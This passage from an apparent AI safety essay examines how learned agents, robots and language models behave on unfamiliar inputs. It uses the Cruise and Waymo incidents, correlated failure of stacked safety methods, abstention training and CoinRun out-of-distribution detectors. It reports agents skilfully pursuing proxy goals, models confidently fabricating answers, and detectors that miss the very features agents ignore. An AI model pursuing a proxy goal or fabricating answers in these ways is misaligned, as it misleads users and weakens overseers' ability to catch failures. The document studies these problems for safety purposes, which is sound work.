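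The argument for breakdown is therefore much stronger if an agent can lose skill at its task without losing the ability to stop safely. Let *H* be the distance from training conditions at which the agent can no longer bring itself to a safe state. Making *S* smaller than *G* prevents skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, but *H* must also be larger than any distance the agent is likely to meet. That is hard to achieve when driving and stopping depend on the same cameras and software, which is one reason some engineers use a separate, simpler controller for stopping.

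### The Cruise collision

Driverless taxis have tested fallbacks on public roads, and a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk contributed to Cruise's worst accident. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody on board. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her. It stopped for a fraction of a second, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

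Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Exponent found no faulty hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The car's collision software correctly registered an impact, but it inferred the impact's location from the objects the car had been tracking just before. At that moment the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car.

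The car's fallback after a frontal collision would have been an emergency stop. After a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software ordered it to move.

| Seconds after the taxi hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software registers a collision and places it at the side |
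| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The pedestrian's body resists the car's motion and a wheel slips |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Cruise had already built a cautious default into this software, which treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person, whether or not the car had recognised it as one. Exponent therefore concluded that the car's intermittent recognition of the pedestrian did not affect its choice of fallback. The software did not apply a similarly cautious default to the location of whatever the car had hit.

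The fallback failed competently rather than incoherently, because the car carried out a sensible plan, getting out of traffic, on the basis of a false belief. The manoeuvre ended through something closer to breakdown. The car's cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. The car stopped because it interpreted the difference between its wheel speeds as a mechanical malfunction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

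Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath. He suggests Cruise may have chosen otherwise because it had faced intense criticism for stranded taxis that blocked traffic. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software running in 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said that a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

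The accident also gives reason to doubt that people quickly notice a failing machine. Remote staff saw and heard the collision almost at once, yet Cruise first classified it as minor. The message informing the rest of the company that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours later.

### What "minimal risk condition" means

Cruise called the state that the car was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering association SAE defines the vocabulary of automated driving. It means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard.

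A car in a minimal risk condition is thus not necessarily in a safe state. Its safety depends on its surroundings, and a place that is safe for a stopped car at noon may be on an ambulance's route an hour later.

Regulators still rely on the idea. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, has considered what an automated lorry should do if police divert it onto roads outside the conditions that its manufacturer designed it for. The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) mentions moving to a minimal risk condition as one possibility. That may be sensible for one lorry, but if an accident closes a motorway and a dozen lorries from the same company all stop on the diversion, nobody will get through.

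### The San Francisco power cut

Something similar happened to Waymo, another driverless taxi company, on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

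The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Heavy traffic and other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

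The cars had mostly interpreted their situation correctly. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests in its early days "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

The harm came from where the cars waited and how many there were. After a city hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also put the number of stalled taxis at over 1,500, but Waymo's figures suggest that this was the number of stops rather than taxis.

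Calling Waymo did not help much. City dispatchers called its line for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

A fallback that copes with ordinary trouble can fail suddenly, as a small calculation shows. The figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car. Suppose 800 cars share 20 workers, and each request takes a worker half a minute. Together the workers can answer 2,400 requests an hour.

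- On a normal day, each car asks for help once in four hours of driving. That makes 200 requests an hour, and the workers answer almost immediately.
- In a small outage, 100 of the cars ask after every six minutes of driving. The total rises to 1,175 requests an hour, which is still within the workers' capacity.
- In a large outage, all 800 cars ask after every six minutes of driving. The workers can now answer each car only once every 20 minutes, so it drives for six minutes and waits for 14.

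Each car in this example behaves the same way in the large outage as the 100 cars did in the small one. Testing a single car, or even the whole fleet in a small outage, would not have revealed the problem.

The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, commented that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first. That is difficult if both the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

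Waymo has since made its cars less cautious in blackouts. It can now mark a region as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These changes should help in the next power cut, mainly by making the cars better at driving through it. They do not give a car that still has to wait a better place to wait, and the next problem that affects every car may not involve traffic signals.

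California's new rules deal more directly with fleets. The DMV adopted them in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Companies must report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size or where it operates, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can electronically close areas to driverless vehicles during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. By limiting fleet size, the DMV can treat the number of identical vehicles as a source of risk in itself.

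### When every copy fails together

Suppose each of 800 taxis is stuck 1% of the time, so that on average eight are stuck at any moment. If they get stuck for unrelated reasons, the number will hardly ever exceed 20, and a city can cope with that. If they all get stuck at once for the same reason, the number is zero 99% of the time and 800 the other 1%. The average is the same in both cases, so a company that reports only how often its cars get stuck would not reveal the difference.

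Copies of a learned agent are especially likely to fail together, because they run the same trained network. An unfamiliar input that makes one copy stop will probably make the others stop too. If a popular new mug confuses one coffee robot, thousands of owners will go without coffee on the same morning, which does little harm. Simultaneous failures would do much more harm if the agents dispatched ambulances or ran a power grid.

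Backups also give less protection when their failures are correlated. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical units for measuring its position and movement. Their designers had specified that a unit should shut down if it detected an error, because they expected faults to be random, so that the other unit could take over. During the launch, a number grew too large for the software to store. Both units ran the same software, so they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Shutting down on an error is a fail-safe rule, but the rocket had no safe state to fall back on, and the second unit could not protect it against a fault in the design they shared.

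Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safety methods. Many developers plan to combine several imperfect methods so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. With ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single method.

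Even a small shared weakness cancels most of the benefit. Let *c* be the probability of a condition that defeats every method at once, and suppose that otherwise each of *n* methods fails independently with probability *p*. Then:

probability that all fail = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

With ten methods, *p* at 10% and *c* at 1%, the result is almost exactly 1%. That is a hundred million times what it would be if the failures were fully independent, and adding more methods of the same kind would not reduce it.

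Dung and Mai assessed whether each of seven conditions might make each of seven methods fail. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all require few extra resources and fit easily into current practice. These three methods share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai judge that one condition, dangerous generalisation outside training (which includes goal misgeneralisation), could make six of the seven methods fail. The exception is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. It would probably be much less capable than current models for some time.

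Dung and Mai base these judgements on theory rather than measurements and describe them as exploratory. They also left out methods designed for distribution shift. Still, their analysis suggests that several common safeguards are most likely to fail together in unfamiliar conditions. A mechanism that made agents break down in those conditions would therefore be unusually valuable if it failed for different reasons than those safeguards do.

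That independence is hard to get from a single network. If the coffee robot's network does not detect that the vase is unusual, the robot will neither avoid it nor stop for it. In the Cruise collision, the software that chose the fallback relied on the same object tracking that had lost the pedestrian, and a signal from the wheels finally stopped the car.

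## What neural networks do by default on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network would be easier to make safe if it defaulted to a harmless output on unfamiliar inputs, the equivalent of the lift's spring-loaded brake. Many networks do fall back on a default output, but whether it is harmless depends largely on how developers trained the network.

### The best answer without looking

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as images or texts became less like the training data, a network's predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer. This was usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. Machine learning researchers have mostly believed instead that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong.

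"Best" here depends on the *loss function*, the formula for how wrong a prediction is, which training tries to minimise. If the training examples have correct answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and *L* is the loss, the optimal constant solution is the value of *c* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*c*, *y*ᵢ)

Kang and colleagues tested three loss functions, each suited to a different kind of prediction.

| What the network predicts | Loss function | Best constant answer |
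|---|---|---|
| The probability of each label | Cross-entropy | How often each label occurred in training |
| The reward for each possible choice | Mean squared error | The average reward for each choice |
| A number with a margin of uncertainty | Gaussian negative log-likelihood | The average of the training values, with their overall spread as the margin |

The experiments used eight training datasets. Networks trained on ordinary photographs were tested on corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions. Others were trained on shop pictures of household objects and tested on clip art, or trained to recognize broad categories of living or non-living things and tested on kinds absent from the training data. The remaining tests used skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by different customers.

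Kang and colleagues scored how far each test set lay from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The score was the average probability that the classifier correctly assigned to the test set, so 0.5 means it could not distinguish them and 1 means it always could. Test sets with higher scores generally produced predictions closer to the constant. The researchers acknowledge that the score is imperfect. If a network has learned from cars of every colour, a test set of only red cars will score high even though the network should handle it well.

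### Why the input stops mattering

A typical network layer computes σ(*W*φ + *b*), where φ is the signal from the previous layer and *W* is a grid of learned weights. The *bias* *b* is a learned constant that the layer adds regardless of the input. The function σ is often a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Training shapes *W* to respond strongly to patterns in the training data. Kang and colleagues found that signals from unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so *W*φ tends to be smaller, especially in later layers. The losses compound, so if each of ten layers passed on 80% as much signal as it would for a familiar input, only about a tenth as much would reach the end. As the signal shrinks, the biases dominate the output. When the team calculated their networks' output with no signal entering a late layer, it was close to the optimal constant solution.

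Suppose a coffee robot has learned to recognise objects from pictures that were 50% mugs, 30% bowls and 20% spoons, and that its network's biases alone reproduce those proportions. The network gives each object a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. A clear picture of a spoon adds 6 to the spoon's score.

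| Signal for "spoon" | Spoon | Mug | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (clear picture) | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 83% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| 0 (no usable signal) | 20% | 50% | 30% |

Networks that predicted a margin of uncertainty gave a larger margin on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if outputs move toward the optimal constant solution. Unfamiliar inputs therefore do not simply make every output smaller.

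The theory behind this is less complete than the measurements. Kang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised deep network, only signals within a very narrow range of directions keep their strength through to the last layer. They also showed that the final bias depends on the training examples nearest the boundary between classes. This bias matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the rest.

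The pattern also has exceptions. When the team altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a network, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs for a network that estimates people's ages. Its estimates rose with the noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore strengthen a signal if it resembles something the network learned to detect.

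### How rewards set the default

Developers can use this drift to make a network cautious. In one of the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a network sorted photographs into ten equally common classes or abstained. It earned 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network predicted the reward for each choice, and a simple program took the choice with the highest prediction. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

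0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5

For a clear photograph, the ideal prediction is 1 for the right class and −4 for each of the others. As the photographs became noisier, the predictions for all ten classes moved towards −3.5, while the prediction for abstaining stayed near 0. The program therefore abstained more often, even though it had no built-in detector for unfamiliar images.

If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.05, a blind guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055 on average. This is more than 0, so the same drift would lead the program to guess. The default changes when the penalty passes one-ninth, or about 0.11.

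The team compared this method with an ordinary classifier on four datasets. Both earned about the same on familiar images. The ordinary classifier never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label in training, and it fell further behind as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues use the comparison to show that two networks with similar performance in familiar conditions can have very different defaults. They do not present their method as the best way to decide when to abstain.

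The trick works only if blind guesses lose points on average. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 4, always guessing a class that makes up a share *p* of the training data earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average, which is positive once *p* exceeds 80%. A coffee robot that had seen mugs in 85% of its training pictures would therefore treat an unrecognisable object as a mug by default.

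This is a serious problem for agents, because in many tasks one routine works almost every time. In CoinRun, for example, moving right was useful in nearly every training situation. An agent that could get no useful information from the screen might well keep running right, so its default behavior would be to pursue the proxy goal. Kang and colleagues did not test agents that take a series of actions, but they suggest doing so in future work.

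### High confidence far from the data

An earlier proof appears to contradict the drift towards a cautious constant prediction. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier assign almost all its probability to one class.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change along straight lines. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it steadily outwards. It must eventually enter a region that it never leaves, and there the score for class *k* is

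α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are fixed for that region. The lead of the top class over the others therefore grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability approaching 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.1α, confidence is 73% at α = 10 and 99.3% at α = 50. The theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical *v*ₖ in the region, which is almost always true of trained networks.

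Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, but the problem still appears in practice. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1. When they brought the pixels back within the allowed range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

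The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Multiplying an input strengthens the signals inside the network, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested changes that weakened them. The digits altered to mislead a network also fit this explanation, since they strengthened the signals and pushed predictions away from the constant.

The two groups also describe a partial drift towards the constant answer differently. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on ordinary test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. That drop is a move towards the constant answer's 10%, but an engineer who needed the network to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs would call it a failure.

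A network's design also affects its behaviour far from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses a theory of very wide networks to prove that a single step of *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size, keeps the output bounded however extreme the input. The output of a standard network can grow without bound. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly limits the claim that networks diverge to those that have no normalisation and predict numbers of unlimited size. It adds that a network that settles on a plausible constant may be more dangerous in one respect, because a middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. A bounded output can also be unsafe, since a voltage within its limits can still swing a robot's arm into somebody.

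Developers can also build in a default explicitly. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score provably exceeds the others' far from the training data. Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise, including the noise images most likely to produce confident answers. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. On photographs of other objects, which look much more like its training data, confidence stayed at 76%.

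### Default answers in language models

Language models can acquire a default late in training. After learning from a huge body of text, a model usually goes through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model learns its default from fine-tuning questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. It cannot work out the right answers to these questions, but it can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they tend to have.

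The team tested this with Meta's Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on multiple-choice questions whose answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second copy, they kept the familiar questions balanced but chose unfamiliar ones whose answers were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

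They then fine-tuned models on short factual questions. When they labeled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, the model gave that response equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To teach a model this caution, the labels therefore have to be on questions that are unfamiliar to that model.

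Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. A right answer earned 2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four options had an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when abstaining earned −3 and increasingly abstained when it earned 0.

The same method can make a reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar claims, which is close to Millidge's suggestion of assuming that uncertain outcomes are bad. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on Llama 2's own answers. Most of the facts in those answers that were unfamiliar to the reward model were wrong, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They trained another on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with broader knowledge, and it overrated unfamiliar claims. A language model trained with the pessimistic reward model wrote plot summaries in which 80% of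 the facts were true, compared with 54% for one trained with the other reward model.

More recent experiments show how sensitive the default can be. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models on medical exam questions. The models received a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a varying amount for "I don't know", so a blind guess among the four options earned −0.5 on average.

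| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite 2B abstains | Granite 2B correct | Qwen3 4B abstains | Qwen3 4B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 46% | 6.5% | 60% |
| 0 | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. But at a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, including those it had once got right. Granite was right about half the time, so answering everything earned roughly nothing on average, and always abstaining earned more. Qwen kept most of its correct answers and cut its wrong ones from 39% to 10%. A cautious default seems to lose fewer correct answers when a model can tell which questions it is likely to get right.

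Reinforcement learning can also fail to make a response the default if the model almost never tries it. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training and on none afterwards, so the training rarely had an abstention to reward. Most influential tests also give no credit for admitting uncertainty, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave admissions of uncertainty the same reward as correct answers, Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55% of one set of factual questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong.

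Without training to abstain, more capable models can fail in more misleading ways by default. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models to list facts about invented people and things, so no correct answer existed. Small models in the Pythia family mostly repeated themselves. The share of fabricated answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Repetition is close to an incoherent failure and easy to spot, whereas a fluent list of imaginary books is coherent and harder to spot. These are old models, and most had little or no training to abstain.

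Newer models differ widely in how they respond to questions about people they do not know. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested what models know about particular people. Some models often replied that they did not know a person, while others always produced a confident biography. Anthropic's researchers reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku by default treats a question as one it cannot answer, and that internal signals for familiar names switch this default off. In one case the model invented a paper title for an author whose work it did not know, apparently because it recognised the author's name.

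Other models lean towards answering from the start. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain, just before the first word of its reply. On average, the models favoured answering on 27% of unanswerable questions, even though their internal signals partly distinguished these from answerable ones. Components in early layers pushed towards an answer, and later components that pushed towards abstaining were often too weak to reverse this.

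### Robots that repeat familiar movements

A robot can still make skilled movements when its inputs are unfamiliar. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 30 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to grasp a cup. The arm's *diffusion policy* starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. When given pictures of a cat and a dog, the policy closely reproduced one or two of the movement sequences from its training instead of becoming erratic.

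The policy had learned from very little data, and He and colleagues think much larger datasets might lead to generalisation instead of replay. Still, the result shows that an agent can remain skilled even when it sees an extremely unfamiliar image. Drifting to the average movement would not necessarily be safer either. If half the demonstrators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, their average movement would hit the vase.

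Larger robot models, which take written instructions as well as images, also repeat familiar movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed simulated tasks on which such models normally succeed more than 90% of the time. When they removed the target object, the arm grasped at the air where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that when the instruction named a different object, the robot nearly always went for the original one.

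### A coin in a new place

The drift towards a constant depends on internal signals getting weaker, and moving an object may hardly weaken them. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, the walls, monsters and platforms still looked as they had in training. The coin was also familiar and covered little of the screen. The agent's network could therefore still produce strong signals for running and jumping instead of falling back on its bias terms.

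Dietterich and Guyer's more general explanation, the *familiarity hypothesis*, is that image networks recognise novelty mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) found support for this in networks trained on handwritten digits, which were worse at rejecting characters from other alphabets than at rejecting noise. Hein and colleagues' figures are also consistent with the hypothesis. Their digit network averaged 82% confidence on letters, which share many strokes with digits, but only 46% on noise.

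A network's early layers may carry information about new features that later layers weaken. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights suppress features that did not help to separate the training classes, including some that would reveal an unknown object. Their method recognised unknown objects better by using the features from both before and after this suppression. A coffee robot that never needed to notice vases might likewise weaken its "vase" signal while its "mug" and "kettle" signals stay strong.

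Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest current parallel to the moved coin in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They had six robot models pick up objects in simulated scenes, then swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now lay. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

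The parts of π0.5 that process the object's name did attend to the object's new position, so Zhang and colleagues blocked different routes by which the instruction could affect the movement. By the stricter count they used for this test, the unaltered model reached the object 29 times. It never did when they blocked the route through the image, but it succeeded 64 times when they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movement. The model had apparently learned to associate the instruction's words with a place, and this association often overrode what the camera showed. When objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference (the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

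Such a robot has plenty of signal, but much of it points to the wrong place. Weakening every signal equally would not help unless the robot's default were also safe. The drift towards a constant may reduce *S*, the distance at which skill fails, for blurred or noisy images. It does little when familiar objects change places or one new object appears in a familiar room, and in those cases *G*, the distance at which the goal goes wrong, can be very small. A badly fogged camera might make the coffee robot fall back on its default, but a vase on an otherwise ordinary worktop probably would not.

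## Detecting that a situation is unfamiliar

If a network has no harmless default, designers can add a detector that stops the agent, or makes it ask for help, when its surroundings look unfamiliar. Disabling the agent's skill would make *S* smaller than *G*, but only if the detector reacts before the agent's behaviour starts to fit a proxy goal. The coffee robot's detector would have to react to a single vase.

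### Scores and thresholds

An *OOD detector* computes a score *s*(*x*) that should be higher the less an input *x* resembles the training data, and flags *x* if the score is above a threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. Designers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the agent will meet, so they often set *t* using familiar ones, for instance at the score that only 5% of them exceed.

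The simplest score is one minus the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the probability a classifier gives to its top answer. If the coffee robot's network assigns a probability of 0.83 to an object being a spoon, the score is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17.

Another score comes from an *ensemble*, a group of networks that developers train separately on the same data. It measures how far the networks disagree:

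disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

*H* is *entropy*, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, which is 0 when a network gives one answer a probability of 1, and 1 when it gives two answers a probability of ½ each. The figures below are invented and describe two networks that can answer only "mug" or "bowl".

| Object | Network 1: mug | Network 2: mug | Top probability, averaged | Disagreement |
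|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in plain view | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Mug half hidden by a cloth | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Vase that the networks read differently | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Vase that both networks take for a mug | 97% | 97% | 97% | 0 |

The top probability cannot separate the hidden mug from the first vase, but disagreement can. Neither score reveals the second vase.

A third kind of score measures distance. *Deep SVDD* trains a network φ to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a fixed point *c*, and the score for an input *x* is the distance from φ(*x*) to *c*. The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features an existing classifier has learned. It measures how far an input's features lie from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much those features normally vary.

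### False alarms when unfamiliar situations are rare

Suppose one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar steps and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Over 100,000 steps:

| | Steps | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Fewer than 2% of the 5,090 alarms are genuine. At one step a second, the owner would get about three alarms a minute for 28 hours and would probably switch the detector off. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

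The detector could wait for three flagged steps in a row. If false alarms were independent, only about one in 8,000 familiar steps (0.05³) would complete such a run. But successive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm will often cause the next. Waiting also gives the robot's arm time to reach the vase.

### A CoinRun agent that can ask for help

CoinRun, where an agent runs past a coin that experimenters have moved, is a demanding test for a detector because little else changes. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a *mentor*, a person or system that knows what to do. Their mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. At every step, a detector decided whether the first agent chose its own action or took one from the mentor.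 The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The team ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking, because the value of a mentor's time varies widely between uses.

The first five scores were based on the agent's action probabilities: the highest probability, the probability of the action it chose, the raw network outputs behind each of these, and the entropy of the whole distribution. The thresholds were percentiles of the scores on the training levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked for help whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

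All five scores helped the agent get the coin more often, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Training levels had ended at that wall, so standing there with nothing happening was new to it. Another result suggests that the moved coin hardly affected these scores. A threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on almost exactly 20% of steps in the new levels, and other percentiles matched similarly. If the new levels had made the agent less certain overall, it would have asked more often.

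Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD. On the raw image, it barely beat the action scores, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better with features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network, and the agent then asked for help throughout the level. Even so, the team found no correlation between the agent's requests and the appearance of the coin.

They then tried asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step. This clearly beat all five action scores and roughly equalled Deep SVDD. The team suspects that random requests did well because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

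Czempin, Trinh and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 with a different rule for handing over control and a different baseline. The new baseline chose at random, at the start of each level, whether the mentor would play it, rather than asking for help at random on each step. Plaut, a member of both teams, summarises the results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After the agent asks | The mentor chooses one action | The mentor keeps control until the level ends |
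| Highest action probability | Clearly worse than asking at random on each step | One of the two best methods |
| Asking at random on each step | About as good as Deep SVDD | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | Better than the action scores | No better than handing over random levels |
| Ensemble | Not tested | No better than handing over random levels |

The new hand-over rule probably explains why the highest action probability did so much better. In 2024, an agent that asked at the wall got one step of help and could then run back into the wall. In 2026, the mentor could walk all the way back to the coin, so asking late did little harm.

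Asking for help at random on each step also benefits from this, because the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked. At 1% a step, an agent has asked by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 500 in more than 99%. An agent that happens to run into the coin ends the level early, probably before asking, while one that gets stuck at the wall will almost certainly ask. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests a version in which the agent dies there. A coffee robot that asks for help after breaking the vase would have much the same problem as an agent in that version, because the harm would already be done.

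### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much room for improvement there was, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two controllers on the test levels. Each learned when to use the agent's action and when to use the mentor's. Both did far better than any detector, and better even than the mentor playing alone. Designers would not normally have the test levels, so these controllers only show what is possible.

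One controller received the raw image as input. It requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features, and it requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often lay in the test levels.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, which fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. A detector built on those features cannot react to anything they do not represent. The things an agent ignores are also the most likely to make its proxy goal differ from the intended one, so such a detector is least effective in the cases where designers most need it.

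The evidence about the coin is indirect, though, because the features came from a late layer, and earlier layers may still represent the coin. Training a probe to detect the coin in each layer would show whether they do.

Classifiers lose information in a similar way at their last layer, which computes outputs as *Wz*, where *z* is the list of features and *W* is a grid of weights. If a vase differs from a mug only in a part of *z* that *W* turns into zero, the network gives both the same probabilities. *CORE* (2026) describes this loss as a blind spot of every score based on a network's outputs.

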